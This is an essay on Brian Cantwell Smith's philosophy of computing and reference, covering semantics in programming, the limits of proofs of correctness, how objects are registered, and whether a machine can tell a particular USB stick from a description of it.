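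Computer theorists respect the restriction even when they describe machines in purely mathematical terms. One could write a rule that a machine changes state only if the Emperor of Japan is thinking about the symbol on its tape. The rule is clear enough, but no machine could follow it. Smith argued that if theorists allowed such rules, everything would be computable and the theory would collapse.

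Physical instruments cannot detect most reference. No instrument beside Reyes's bed could register that a nurse in the canteen has just mentioned her, but whether the nurse's remark is true still depends on Reyes.

Memory addresses are an important exception. An address is a binary numeral that names a location in memory, and engineers wire the hardware so that sending the address along certain lines gives access to that location. The machine can therefore reach what the symbol names. Smith thought computer science had mistaken this special case for the general one.

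### The current floor and the highest-paid employee

Programmers give names, called identifiers, to the items a program works with. A program for a lift might use CURRENT-FLOOR, and a payroll program might use HIGHEST-PAID-EMPLOYEE. When the program runs, each identifier leads to a location in memory that holds a numeral or a record. But the programmer who wrote CURRENT-FLOOR was thinking of a floor in a building. If the lift is at the sixth floor while the memory still holds a 7, the identifier leads to the correct memory location, but the number stored there is not the lift's current floor.

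The two relations are easy to confuse as long as there is one label for each thing and one thing for each label. Smith collected cases where labels and things don't match up this way. Suppose someone has entered both Michigan State and Montana State as "MSU". A program asked whether two students attend the same university compares the labels and answers "true", even if one student is in Michigan and the other in Montana. One person can also have two labels. Just after submitting his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, the philosopher John Haugeland was registered as a student in a course he was teaching. If a university numbers students and staff separately, a program that compares the numbers will answer "false" when asked whether the teacher is one of the students.

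According to Smith, both answers would count as semantically correct under the standard theory of programming languages. In logic and philosophy, semantics is the study of how symbols relate to what they stand for. In computer science, the semantics of an expression is what happens inside the machine when it processes the expression, or a mathematical description of that. In this sense, HIGHEST-PAID-EMPLOYEE refers to a location in memory, not to a woman with a large salary. If the program lowers a figure in her record from 5,000 to 4,000, the theory can describe the change to the record but not the cut in her pay.

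The vocabulary makes the change hard to notice. In a lecture abstract on Canal-U's *Smith, Brian Cantwell* page, Smith listed "symbol", "semantics", "reference" and "value" among the terms that computer science had inherited from logic. In Smith's view, the field kept the words but used them for relations inside the computer, which left programmers with no technical term for the relation between a record and the person it describes. Smith found the same change in the work of Allen Newell, a founder of AI. Newell began by saying that symbols stand for things, but then defined that relation so that both the symbol and what it stands for lie within the system.

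Smith traced the habit to the lowest level of programming. An instruction such as "copy the contents of this location to that one" is about locations in memory, and carrying it out affects those same locations. A description of what happens therefore also describes what the instruction is about, so one theory covers both. Smith used the term "blanket mechanism" for the resulting assumption that a theory of computing need only cover what is effective. The assumption stayed in place when programs began to deal with employees and universities.

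Language theorists can reasonably reply that they need definitions precise enough to prove things about languages and compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, and that no compiler can determine which university "MSU" names. On this view, "semantics" is just a technical term with a narrow use, and programmers know perfectly well what their identifiers are about. Smith agreed that programmers know this and admired their skill at keeping track of it. But he answered that masons had built St Mark's in Venice without a theory of forces, and that this was no argument against having one. He also expected trouble as people handed over more programming to automated systems, because a human programmer's unspoken understanding would no longer be there to supply what the theorists' definitions leave out.

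His remedy came from logic. A logician can show, without checking whether the premises are true, that a rule of inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Similarly, a programming language could let programmers declare that certain identifiers name things in the world and state other assumptions, such as that no two universities share a label. Someone could then show that the program's answers are right if the assumptions hold. This would make the identifiers' relation to the world part of the theory, though the machine would still have no way of telling Michigan from Montana.

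### What a proof of correctness covers

Smith had raised a related problem in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985). Program verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. He argued that such a proof relates the program to a model, a simplified description of the situation in which the program will operate, but does not relate the model to the world.

Suppose the hospital's specification requires an alarm whenever the sensor for patient 12 reads 39 degrees or more. A proof might show that the program never misses such a reading. If the sensor slips off Reyes's arm and lies in the bedclothes, the proof is still valid, but her fever goes unnoticed. The engineers could add slipped sensors to the specification and prove the program correct again. That would give them a better model, but somebody would still have to go to the ward and check whether the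 model matches what happens there.

Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, recalls a demonstration in which a program directed a robot to stack blocks. One block was out of place, so the robot picked it up and dropped it, but the program kept executing "perfectly". The program behaved as intended if judged by its instructions, but not if judged by what happened to the blocks.

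Testing can find such faults where proof can't, because a test puts the robot among real blocks. Smith's argument counts against trying to guarantee a machine's relation to the world by proving things about its program. The same limitation applies to people. A physicist's calculation proves something about a model of a bridge, and the real bridge may still collapse. So the argument doesn't show that machines are worse off than people.

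### Why computers are not purely formal

Searle's argument depends on the premise that programs are purely formal. Smith examined this idea in "The Foundations of Computing" (2002). According to Rapaport's University at Buffalo course notes, *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"* (2010), Smith held that a theory of computing needs a full theory of meaning, and that none of seven familiar accounts of computing provides one. The seven include formal symbol manipulation, following algorithms, calculating functions and processing information.

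Smith denied that computing is formal in any of five senses of the word. "Formal" can mean that symbols work independently of what they mean, that only their syntax matters, that everything is precisely defined, or that the subject is mathematical. The fifth sense concerns a method of analysis.

His main reason, in the University at Buffalo notes, is that real computing is "participatory", meaning that computers are part of the world, take input from it and act in it. By contrast, the usual picture is that symbols are separate from what they stand for and the machine works only on the symbols. Some of a computer's symbols refer to things outside it, and others refer to symbols in the same machine. For instance, a program that records how much memory is free uses some memory to store the record, which changes the amount being recorded.

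In the later draft, Smith also objected to the phrase "purely formal symbols". Logicians contrast the form of an expression with its meaning, so form in this sense applies only to things that could have meaning. Lego bricks fit together because of their shapes, but nobody would say that a Lego house stands up because of its syntax. Anyone who calls a machine's states symbols is already treating them as standing for something.

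Searle could reply that this is a quarrel about words, give up "symbol", and say that a processor responds to voltages, whatever they stand for. Smith would have had to agree, since he held that the distant things a symbol is about don't directly affect the machinery. He even thought this was what was true in the idea that inference is formal. Participation doesn't settle whether a system refers to anything either, because a thermostat takes input from a room and acts on it.

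Smith and Searle draw different conclusions from this. Smith pointed out that brains are under the same restriction. A nurse's neurons respond to the chemicals and currents that reach them, not to the fact that Reyes is two floors up, yet the nurse can think about Reyes. Human minds therefore show that a physical system can refer to things beyond its causal reach while working entirely by effective means. If that is right, responding only to effective properties cannot be what prevents a computer from referring. Searle would say that brains have causal powers that computers lack. Smith needed a different explanation of where present machines fall short, because nothing in his account of computing prevents them from referring.

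### The objection that interpretation is irrelevant

Some computer scientists would say that meaning has nothing to do with computing as such. Automata theory, the study of abstract machines like the adder, describes states and transitions but not what they stand for. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires, does much the same. One can follow any program from start to finish without knowing what any of its symbols mean.

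Rapaport discusses an example from the philosophers Georges Rey and Jerry Fodor that illustrates the objection. One computer simulates the Six Day War and another plays chess, but both happen to go through exactly the same internal steps. The war and the chess game therefore seem to be only descriptions that people have added.

Smith replied that the same is true of logic and of writing. One can describe each step of a proof as a rearrangement of marks without mentioning that anyone has inferred a conclusion, or record where every speck of ink lies on a page without mentioning letters or what the text means. Both descriptions might be complete in their own terms, but neither would be a theory of inference or of writing. He added that most possible arrangements of ink are not writing in any language, and that most possible sequences of machine states are not programs that anyone would write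 or could understand. People choose the few that interest them because of their meaning.

Rapaport also reports a case from the philosopher Michael Rescorla that supports Smith. Two machines run the same program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest number that divides both). Given the numerals "115" and "20", the program returns "5". That is correct on the machine that uses decimal numerals. On the machine that uses base thirteen, the same inputs stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. Rescorla concludes that only the decimal machine is executing the program for greatest common divisors. The two machines do the same thing only in the sense that they manipulate numerals in the same way, and that does not explain why one of them gives the right answer.

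So the reply refutes the claim that a theory of state changes is a complete theory of computing, but it doesn't show that the meaning belongs to the machine. Ink on a page has only derived intentionality, which means it is about things only because people use it that way. If computing resembles writing in this respect, its semantic relations may be real and still depend on people. Smith's own examples suggest this, since people are the ones who want the primes, read "MSU" as a university and notice that the adder has dropped a carry.

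Smith returned to the problem in a postscript to the draft, where he asked what keeps relations to distant things in good order when those things can't intervene. He thought such relations might well be represented by the enormous number of weights in a trained neural network, which are the adjustable values that determine how it responds. He found it much harder to say what would ensure the representations are correct. Brains manage this, but he admitted he couldn't explain how. He did not think it was beyond machines in principle, and wrote in the epilogue that people were starting to build artificial instances of the ability.

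## How objects are picked out and kept in mind when out of reach

A nurse can think about Ana Reyes after Reyes has gone home, although nothing passes between them. Smith tried to explain how this is possible in his book *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). He argued that the world doesn't come already divided into objects, so anyone who thinks about objects has to divide it up, and that we come to treat part of the world as an object by keeping track of it while we are out of contact with it.

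### Dividing up the world

Smith later illustrated the first claim with the islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario. According to a review in the London Review of Books, he compared a map of the bay with an aerial photograph that also shows the terrain under the water. Every island on the map has a sharp outline, so the islands are easy to count, but in the photograph it is hard to tell where an island ends and the sea begins, or how many islands there are. A mapmaker has to decide whether a bare ledge counts as an island, and whether two rocks that join just below the surface are one island or two. Smith thought this difficulty arises because the bay contains more detail than any list of islands can capture, not because language is vague.

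Smith used "registration" to mean finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. Toribio quotes his explanation that to register is to "parse, make sense of as, find there to be, structure". He wanted a term that did not assume a mind on one side and a finished object on the other. "Perception" was unsuitable because we perceive only what is present but can register what is absent.

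One can register part of the world without registering an object. Someone who says "it's raining" reports what is happening outside but doesn't single out a thing that rains. Holliday's *New Philosophy for a New Millennium* repeats another of Smith's examples, in which the Count of Monte Cristo is thrown into the sea in a sack. The Count registers the sea, but not as one thing among others. To register an object, he would have to tell it apart from other things and treat it as the same thing when it changes, as we do with a keyboard after pressing a key.

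In Toribio's summary, Smith held that physics describes forces and fields at particular places and times but has no criteria for where one object stops and the next begins. On this view, physicists talk about objects because they couldn't calculate anything otherwise.

### Why symbolic AI started too late

For several decades AI researchers left this work out of their systems. In symbolic AI, programmers decided beforehand which objects and properties there were, gave the program a symbol for each, and had it reason with the symbols. The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down human common sense in a form a computer could use. According to the London Review of Books, it took more than a thousand years of labour and accumulated more than 24 million facts. To record that Martin Luther burned a papal bull, its engineers had to distinguish the gathering his followers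 attended from the combustion, and the document from the papal authority he was also attacking.

Smith criticised the thinking behind Cyc in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991), a reply to the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum. They expected a machine to become intelligent once it had enough explicit knowledge. Smith objected that they had neglected how a representation's meaning depends on its context and use, and on whether the system takes part in the world it describes. A printed encyclopedia works without any of this only because its readers know what the articles are about.

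In *On the Origin of Objects*, Smith described a mistake that such projects invite, which he called an "inscription error". A theorist builds assumptions about what exists into a system, then later reads them back out as if they were discoveries. Toribio's example is AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that was very successful at mathematics. Lenat later conceded that much of this success came from mathematical knowledge already implicit in LISP, the programming language he wrote it in.

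Divisions made in advance can also fail in use. One standard medical terminology classifies arteries as soft tissue, which is reasonable if soft tissue is anything that isn't bone. A program that reasons from this will group an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the body's main artery, with disorders of soft tissue, where few doctors would look for it.

This criticism applies less to neural networks, which start with something like pixel values and learn which patterns matter. Smith took their success as evidence that intelligence depends on detail below the level of ready-made concepts. But people often supply the divisions for these networks too, for instance by labelling the photographs they learn from. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, says that language models "are handed the world on a silver platter" in the form of human writing.

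Children borrow most of their categories, so borrowing alone doesn't show that a system lacks understanding. A better test is how the system responds when those categories stop working. A doctor who finds an aneurysm in an unexpected place can see what is wrong with the classification and change it.

### Between contact and disconnection

Smith's second claim is about how anything can stay directed at what it can't reach. Drossbucket's *The middle distance* (2019) describes examples from Smith's book, including two imaginary worlds where representation could never start. One is made entirely of interlocking gears, so no part can move without moving all the rest. The other contains only particles that drift through a void and never interact.

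Our world lies between full coupling and complete disconnection, in a region Smith called the "middle distance". A band can play loud jazz in Helsinki without disturbing monks in Montana. Smith called this looseness "flex or slop". Representation depends on it, since a nurse has to be able to correct a patient's chart without doing anything to the patient.

His main example is an imaginary plant, the super-sunflower, which grows among Californian redwoods. Ordinary sunflowers, as he described them, turn with the sun but stop or droop when it goes behind a tree. The super-sunflower does better:

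1. While the sun is shining on it, the light turns the flower. At this stage the flower is like the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms up.
2. The sun goes behind a redwood, and its light stops steering the flower.
3. The flower makes up for the loss by changing its own state. It keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute, which is roughly how fast the sun moves across the sky (360 degrees in 24 hours).
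4. When the sun comes out again, the flower is already facing in nearly the right direction, and the light takes over.

Smith called the third step "non-effective tracking" because the hidden sun is not acting on the flower at the time, and he considered it "the forerunner of semantics". The flower's direction is still right or wrong depending on where the sun is.

Real sunflowers are fairly similar. Popular Science's *We still don’t fully know how sunflowers turn toward the sun* reports that they have an internal daily clock that anticipates sunrise. If so, they prepare for a sun they can't yet detect, but few people would say they are thinking about it.

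The flower can stay in step with the sun because time passes for both. Smith relied on the same fact to explain clocks in a later paper, "Rehabilitating Representation", which Downes (2009) quotes at length in *Notes on Brian Cantwell Smith, Rehabilitating Representation*. The clockmaker arranges wheels and springs that affect one another so that the hands point to four at the right moment, though nothing in the clock responds to its being four o'clock.

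An example from computing shows why too close a link would be as useless as none. Suppose a computer stores a string of 32 binary digits. To make damage detectable, it counts the 1s, finds nineteen, and stores that number separately as 010011. If a cosmic ray then flips one digit in the string, the stored count will no longer match the number of 1s, and the computer can detect the fault. This works only if the stored count doesn't change with the string. If the count were updated to match every change, the two would always agree and the check would never find anything.

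Reference similarly requires both contact and separation. If the sun's light always fixed the flower's direction, the light would explain that direction completely, and we would not need to say that the flower was tracking anything. Once the flower turns by itself, it can turn too fast and face the wrong way. According to Toribio, Smith held that this separation makes error possible. Contact matters too, because a flower that had turned at the same speed in a cellar all its life would be no more connected to the sun than to anything else that moves at that speed.

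People often refer to things in plain view, such as a mug they are holding. Smith's account can still allow for this if reference depends on being able to stay directed at the mug when it is out of sight, even when that ability is not in use. Numbers are a harder case because they never act on anyone, so nobody can lose contact with them and make up for the loss.

Downes doubts that tracking amounts to representation. A coiled spring will uncoil in certain conditions, he says, but we don't conclude that it represents being uncoiled. He thinks one thing represents another only when a third party interprets it that way. Unlike the super-sunflower, the spring can't get anything wrong. But the flower can be wrong only if it is supposed to face the sun, and something has to set that standard. Toribio mentions that facing the sun gives the super-sunflower a selective advantage, so the plant's evolution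 would set the standard, not an interpreter. Anyone who accepts that biological functions can make states right or wrong, as Dennett does, can give that answer.

### From tracking to taking something as an object

Smith agreed that the super-sunflower doesn't take the sun to be an object. He called the part of the world that does the tracking the "s-region" and the part it tracks the "o-region", to avoid assuming that a subject and an object already existed. In a passage quoted in a comment on Drossbucket, he wrote that simple trackers compensate for the separation between the two regions but don't yet exploit it. To exploit it, the s-region has to "push the relational stability out onto the world".

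An example may help with this step, which is one of the most obscure in the book. As a nurse walks round Reyes's bed, the image of Reyes on the nurse's retina changes size and shape, and it vanishes when the nurse draws the curtain. Once the nurse allows for her own movements, Reyes is what stays constant. She attributes this constancy to Reyes and not to her own experience. Another reader of the blog suggested the example of someone who sees fish in a stream, goes home for a net, asks a friend to heat the pan and comes back. The plan makes sense only if the fish are still there when nobody is looking.

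Smith thought that people rarely keep track of an object alone. Holliday reports that documents, instruments, organisations and social practices help people keep referring to the same object. In a hospital, the wristband and bed number let a dozen staff who have never met keep track of the same patient. Smith concluded that "reference is achieved", meaning that the activities that maintain a reference also make something count as one object, so referring is not a separate job that starts once the object is already there.

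The account is least developed where it matters most for people and machines. Smith said that we pick out properties and relations by processes "analogous" to those we use to pick out objects. Toribio found this disappointing and complained that Smith relied on metaphor where he needed an account of how concepts relate to the properties that make them up. The examples of the flower and the stored count show how a state can remain about something out of reach, but the book has no comparably detailed example of the later steps.

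### What embodied robotics leaves out

From the 1980s on, some researchers reacted against symbolic AI by stressing the body. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes views of this kind, on which the brain is an organ for action, not representation, and intelligent action comes from causal interactions between the body and its surroundings. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can bump into a wall, turn and carry on. It needs no description of the wall because the wall itself stops it.

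Smith shared much of this outlook, including the belief that thinking happens in bodies that take part in the world. But causal interaction is limited to what can act on the body here and now. In the passages that Downes quotes, Smith worried that embodied theories were "unwittingly falling prey to a kind of causal reductionism". He wrote there that a representational system uses what is local to behave appropriately towards what is distant. The vacuum cleaner can deal with the wall through contact alone, but it needs more than contact to return to a charger two rooms away.

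Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* reports that Smith still held this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, where he called the embodied movement important but insufficient. The book's example of a swapped USB stick, discussed in the next section, shows that a computer can be in direct contact with an object and still not know which object it is.

The criticism applies to people who want to do without representation, but not to robotics in general. Many robots keep maps and make predictions about things they can't currently sense. If Smith required only that a system keep track of things while out of contact with them, these robots would already meet his standard.

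### A guidance filter and a robot's map

A missile often has to follow an aircraft that its radar loses for a few seconds. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. Suppose the aircraft was last at position *x* and moving at speed *v*. After *t* seconds without a reading, the filter predicts:

predicted position = *x* + *v* × *t*

When a new reading *z* arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

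new estimate = predicted position + *K* × (*z* − predicted position)

*K* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the reading. If the aircraft is at 1,000 metres, moving at 200 metres per second, when it disappears for three seconds, the filter predicts 1,600 metres. If the radar then reads 1,640 metres and *K* is 0.75, the new estimate is 1,630 metres. The prediction becomes less reliable the longer the aircraft is hidden, so *K* moves closer to 1.

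The filter works like the super-sunflower, but it estimates the target's speed instead of relying on a fixed one, and it tracks how uncertain its estimates are. It also makes some use of the separation, because the missile can steer toward where the aircraft will be. If exploiting the separation required only planning for an absent thing, as the example of the fish may suggest, the filter would already be doing it.

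The simple filter cannot tell whether it is still following the same object. Suppose the aircraft releases a decoy while hidden, and the next reading comes from the decoy. The filter corrects its estimate as usual, and after a few more readings it follows the decoy as accurately as it followed the aircraft. Its two formulas deal only with where the target is, so they cannot distinguish an aircraft that has turned from a different object in roughly the same place.

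Engineers have built trackers to handle this problem. They keep a separate record for each target and compare hypotheses about which target produced each reading. Such a tracker tells targets apart and treats each as the same target over time, which is much of what Smith meant by picking out an individual. But its designers decided that there are targets and that a target is something with a position and a velocity, so on Smith's account the designers did most of the registering.

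A robot that maps a building while moving through it comes closer. It keeps a cupboard on its map after turning a corner, estimates its own position along with the cupboard's, and corrects the map when it returns and finds the cupboard half a metre to the left of its mapped position. But the robot may represent the cupboard only as a patch of floor to avoid. If someone moves the cupboard across the room, the robot may delete one obstacle and add another, with no record that they are the same cupboard.

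Smith would still say that the filter and the robot lack something. Mitchell quotes his condition that, for a system to register an object as an object, the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it". Better tracking would not meet that condition, and whether the condition is reasonable is a separate question.

The objection that designers did the registering is less decisive, because evolution may have given infants some of their ways of dividing the world, and a robot could learn its own categories from experience. Smith gives good reasons to deny that a simple filter registers an aircraft, but he doesn't say how much a tracker must be able to do before it registers one.

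### The objection that objects came first

A realist will say that Smith has confused finding objects with making them. The rocks in Georgian Bay were there before anyone drew a map, and dinosaurs laid eggs before anybody could count them. If objects depended on registration, the nurse would seem to help bring Reyes into existence by keeping track of her.

Smith did not accept that consequence. New Savanna (2022) reports a talk in which he introduced registration through the dispute between realism and constructivism, the view that people construct objects and properties. He said realists are right that there is a world our beliefs must answer to, and constructivists are right that our activities and interests affect how we divide it. He denied that the world comes with one correct division. He also denied that the world as a whole is external to us, because we are part of it, but Reyes can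 still be independent of the nurse.

Smith's main answer to the charge that we could then divide the world into objects however we like is that the world limits which divisions work. For example, a sailor who steers onto a shoal will run aground however he describes it. As Holliday explains, not every region can be held steady and treated as an object, and Smith took it as a brute fact that some can.

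With this answer, Smith concedes a good deal to the realist. If some regions hold together and others don't, the world has some structure before anyone registers it. Reyes's body keeps itself at about 37 degrees and heals its own wounds whether or not a nurse is watching. Even with the islands, where people have to choose a rule for what counts as one, the bay determines how many there are once they have chosen. Toribio observes that the more structure Smith allows the world to have, the closer he comes to traditional realism. She also argues that by using "s-region" and "o-region", even as a temporary aid, he already assumes the split between subject and object that he set out to explain.

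Smith's argument about AI rests on weaker assumptions than his metaphysics. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell quotes his view that taking the world to consist of distinct objects "is an achievement of intelligence, not a premise" on which intelligence runs. A realist can accept that, because even if Reyes was there all along as one complete person, a newborn or a machine would still have to learn to pick her out, follow her behind a curtain and recognise her when she came back.

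## Whether a machine can tell a thing from a description of it

A simple radar tracker will follow a decoy as steadily as it followed the aircraft. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith used a similar case to argue that a computer might not be directed at a particular object even when that object is plugged into it.

Drossbucket reproduces a passage in which Smith describes a user telling a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer obeys, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to that one. Smith's complaint was that the computer not only copies the file to the wrong stick but also "has no resources with which to comprehend the situation as different", because it cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that fits the description at that moment.

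In philosophy, a singular thought is a thought about a particular thing rather than about whatever fits some description. Suppose a hospital manager who has never visited the ward decides that its tallest patient should have a longer bed. The decision is about whoever is tallest, so if a taller patient arrives tomorrow, the bed should go to that patient instead. A nurse who sees a man's feet sticking out over the end of his bed may also say that the tallest patient should have a longer bed, but she is thinking about that man, even if he turns out to be only the second tallest. On Smith's account, a computer can at best pick out whatever fits a description, as the manager does.

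### The argument in steps

Smith wrote the argument as continuous prose. It can be set out like this:

1. The user's stick and the trickster's stick are different objects, but each of them is "the stick in slot A" while it is there.
2. A system is directed at the user's stick in particular only if it can distinguish the case where that stick is still in the slot from the case where another has replaced it.
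3. At the moment of copying, everything that acts on the computer may be the same in both cases.
4. So the computer could distinguish the cases only by representing the user's stick in a way that doesn't depend on what is acting on it at that moment.
5. The computer has no such representation. It has only the equivalent of "the stick in slot A".
6. So the computer is not directed at the user's stick in particular.

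There are two sticks, but the command is ambiguous about which one it means. If someone says "give this envelope to the receptionist" and the shift changes, the envelope should go to whoever is now at the desk. "Copy this to the stick in slot A" could likewise mean whichever stick is now in the slot, in which case the computer made no mistake. The user presumably meant her own stick, but Smith's point holds either way, because the computer would do the same thing whichever she meant.

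The claim that nothing detectable need differ is usually false of real computers. Pulling out a stick breaks an electrical connection, and the operating system normally detects that one device has been removed and another connected. Many sticks also have a serial number. According to Microsoft's *Why does Windows not recognize my USB device as the same device* (2004), Windows recognises a device that has a serial number in any port. Without a serial number, Windows treats the same device as new when it is in a different port, because it relies on something close to "the device in this port". Microsoft (2023) adds that macOS and Linux also have ways of identifying devices that lack serial numbers, with similar limitations.

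Smith can set these details aside, since he claimed only that there "need be" no detectable difference. A fast enough trickster with a good enough copy would go undetected, but a copy that good would fool a person too.

### What a person has that the computer lacks

Suppose Ana Reyes has an identical twin, who puts on Reyes's wristband and gets into her bed. The nurse takes the twin's temperature and writes it on Reyes's chart. If being directed at Reyes required noticing the swap, the nurse would not be directed at Reyes, and nobody would be directed at anything that could have a double. So the second step of the argument cannot be about detecting such swaps.

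Unlike the computer, the nurse can work out what to do when somebody tells her about the twin. She realises that the reading on the chart is the twin's and that nobody has taken Reyes's temperature. Reyes must be somewhere else, perhaps without her medicine, so the nurse goes to look for her. She can do this even if she cannot tell the sisters apart by sight. She already understood that somebody else could be in Reyes's bed, so her thoughts about Reyes were never just thoughts about whoever was in it.

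In 1978 the philosopher David Kaplan published an example of an unnoticed swap. A picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has hung behind Kaplan's desk for years. Someone secretly replaces it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the former American vice-president. Without turning round, Kaplan points to the picture and says that it shows one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Kaplan concluded that he had said something false about the picture of Agnew. But he also had the old picture in mind, which explains why he would correct himself when he turned round. The copying computer acts on the trickster's stick, but nothing in its behaviour shows that it had the other stick in mind.

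The second step is therefore more plausible if it requires only that a system could understand, given evidence of the swap, that a different stick was in the slot. It then matters much less that the two cases may look the same at the moment of copying, because they may look the same to the nurse as well. The argument now depends on the fifth step, which is about what the computer represents. That step is an empirical claim about a file-copying routine, and it is true of most such routines, but it doesn't follow that it is true of every machine.

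Even the weaker requirement may be too strong, since a toddler can call for her grandmother before she can make sense of the idea of her grandmother's perfect double. Smith could reply that the toddler does not yet take her grandmother to be an object in his demanding sense. That reply would make the requirement a condition for understanding what one refers to, but it would not settle whether referring also requires it.

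Part of the computer may also represent the user's stick without the computer as a whole being directed at it. Operating systems often keep a copy of a stick's list of files in memory. The computer made this list from the user's stick, so after an unnoticed swap the list would still be accurate about her stick and wrong about the one in the slot. An externalist would say that this history makes the list about her stick. Smith's conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about what the computer can do with the difference between the sticks than about everything stored in its memory.

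### Whether a serial number is only a longer description

An engineer might try to fix the problem by telling the program to copy the file only to the user's stick, which has the serial number 4471. The program will now refuse most other sticks. But "the stick numbered 4471" is another description, and a forger can make a stick that fits it. The engineer can add the manufacturer, the capacity and a list of the files on the stick, but the forger can match those too. None of these additions guarantees that only one stick fits the description.

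Whether the number is just part of a description depends on how the program uses it. Suppose a repair shop changes the number of the user's stick from 4471 to 9902, and the forger produces another stick numbered 4471. If the program takes "the user's stick" to mean only "the stick numbered 4471", it must identify the forgery as the user's stick. It can't represent the possibility that the number now belongs to a different stick. Another program might keep a record of the stick in which the number is one correctable entry. When it receives the repair shop's receipt, it can change the number and keep the record. This program uses the number as evidence of which stick it is dealing with, just as the nurse uses a wristband to identify a patient.

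Some robots already have to decide whether they have seen an object before. *Analytic Concept-Centric Memory for Agentic Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a system in which a robot compares each object it detects with entries in its memory, narrows the entries down to a few candidates and scores each one. If the best score exceeds a threshold, the robot adds the new observation to the entry with that score. Otherwise it creates a new entry. The robot would therefore attach an object's history to a replacement that scored well enough.

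The nurse made the same mistake when she wrote the twin's temperature on Reyes's chart. To tell whether the robot equates objects with their descriptions, one would have to see what it does after learning of its mistake. If it can split the entry in two and work out which observations belong to which object, it is treating the score as evidence. If it can only recompute the score, it will keep treating anything that scores well as the original.

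### Whether human reference escapes the regress

Bertrand Russell thought that descriptions had to rest on acquaintance, or direct awareness. In "Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description" (1911), he held that every proposition we can understand must be made up entirely of things we are acquainted with. These included the colours and shapes in our experience, general qualities such as redness, and perhaps ourselves, but no physical objects or other people. Bismarck might be acquainted with himself, but everyone else has to think of him under a description such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire".

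By this standard the nurse is not acquainted with Reyes, and nobody is acquainted with a USB stick. The computer would then be no less acquainted with the stick than its user is. Many later philosophers hold that people can be acquainted with ordinary objects through perception and memory, which fits better with how the nurse thinks about the man in the short bed. But once they relax the standard, they have to explain why a person looking at a stick is acquainted with it and a computer reading from it is not.

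P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) raised a different problem. General terms alone can't guarantee that a description fits only one thing, however detailed it is, because some distant part of the universe might contain an exact duplicate of everything it mentions, down to the hospital and the woman with a fever. Strawson answered that people also place things in a single system of space and time that includes themselves, and can point to some of the things around them. "The woman in this bed" picks out Reyes even if she has a duplicate on another planet, because the duplicate is not in this bed.

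Strawson's answer also works for the computer, which has a location and a clock. If its log shows that a stick was connected at 14:03, the description "the stick in slot A of this machine at 14:03" fits only the user's stick. It still fits her stick when the stick is in the trickster's pocket, and it never fits the forgery. So some descriptions do single out a particular thing and continue to fit only that thing. Smith's description was "the stick currently in the drive", which a different stick can fit a second later because of the word "currently".

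A system can have such a description in a log without being able to use it. Gareth Evans set out a further condition, which he called Russell's Principle, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It holds that a person can't think about an object without knowing which object it is. In his example, a man once briefly saw two indistinguishable steel balls hanging from the same point and rotating about it. The man now remembers nothing about one ball that he doesn't also remember about the other. According to Evans, the man can't think about just one of the balls, because nothing he knows distinguishes it from the other.

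Evans holds that to know which object you are thinking of, you must know what would make it true that the thing at a certain place and time is that object. The nurse meets this condition because she knows that the woman in the canteen is Reyes if that woman is the one who left the bed and walked there. She can know this even if she has no way to find out whether it happened.

Kripke's speaker who knows only that Feynman was a physicist seems to be a counterexample. Evans could accept that the speaker's words refer to Feynman through other people's use of the name, but deny that the speaker can think about Feynman for himself. Anyone who finds that reply implausible should also reject the demand that a machine know which stick it is dealing with before it can refer to one.

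Knowing how objects behave, as well as where they have been, helps to tell them apart. Brewer (1994) describes the idea that an object's later state depends on both its current properties and what happens to it from outside. If Reyes swallowed a pill at noon, a blood test in the afternoon can show which sister is Reyes. Similarly, a folder that the computer saved to the user's stick yesterday could show which stick is hers. Brewer also points out that one object can appear to us in two quite different ways, and that we learn something when we realise it is the same object, as the user does when she discovers that the stick in the trickster's pocket is the one she had put in slot A. Smith's copying computer could not make that discovery, because it keeps no record of the stick apart from its place in the slot.

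### An agent that suspects a swap

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and act on the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a file to her memory stick. Before copying it, the agent reads in the system log that the connection to slot A, where the stick is plugged in, dropped for two seconds. It tells her "this may not be the same stick". The serial number matches, but a folder that the agent saved there an hour earlier is missing. The agent asks her to check, and she finds that a trickster has swapped the sticks and is holding hers. The agent then reviews its notes and finds that it copied another file just after the connection dropped and recorded that file as being on her stick. It corrects the entry and advises her to erase the copy on the trickster's stick.

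This only takes reading logs, running commands and editing notes, all of which current agents can do. The agent distinguishes the two sticks, and its record of the user's stick doesn't depend on which stick is in the slot. If it can do this reliably, it satisfies the second step of the argument, and the fifth step is false of it.

The agent can't see the stick, but this may not stop it from thinking of the stick as "that one". *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) considers a thinker that has language but no senses. It couldn't base the word "that" on its own perception, but it might take over another speaker's use. If somebody says "that person is hungry", the thinker can reply "OK, that person" and mean the same one. Similarly, the agent could mean the stick that the user is holding. Its thought would then depend on hers, but a nurse who answers a colleague's question about "that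 patient" in another room depends on the colleague in the same way.

Smith could say that the agent has read many stories about swapped objects and is producing the words that usually follow. That is a fair suspicion about a single sentence, but it is less plausible if the agent's later actions fit what it said. The agent has used the distinction between the sticks if it corrects every conclusion that depended on the mistake and leaves the others alone, but not if it says the sticks may have been swapped and then tells the user her file is safe.

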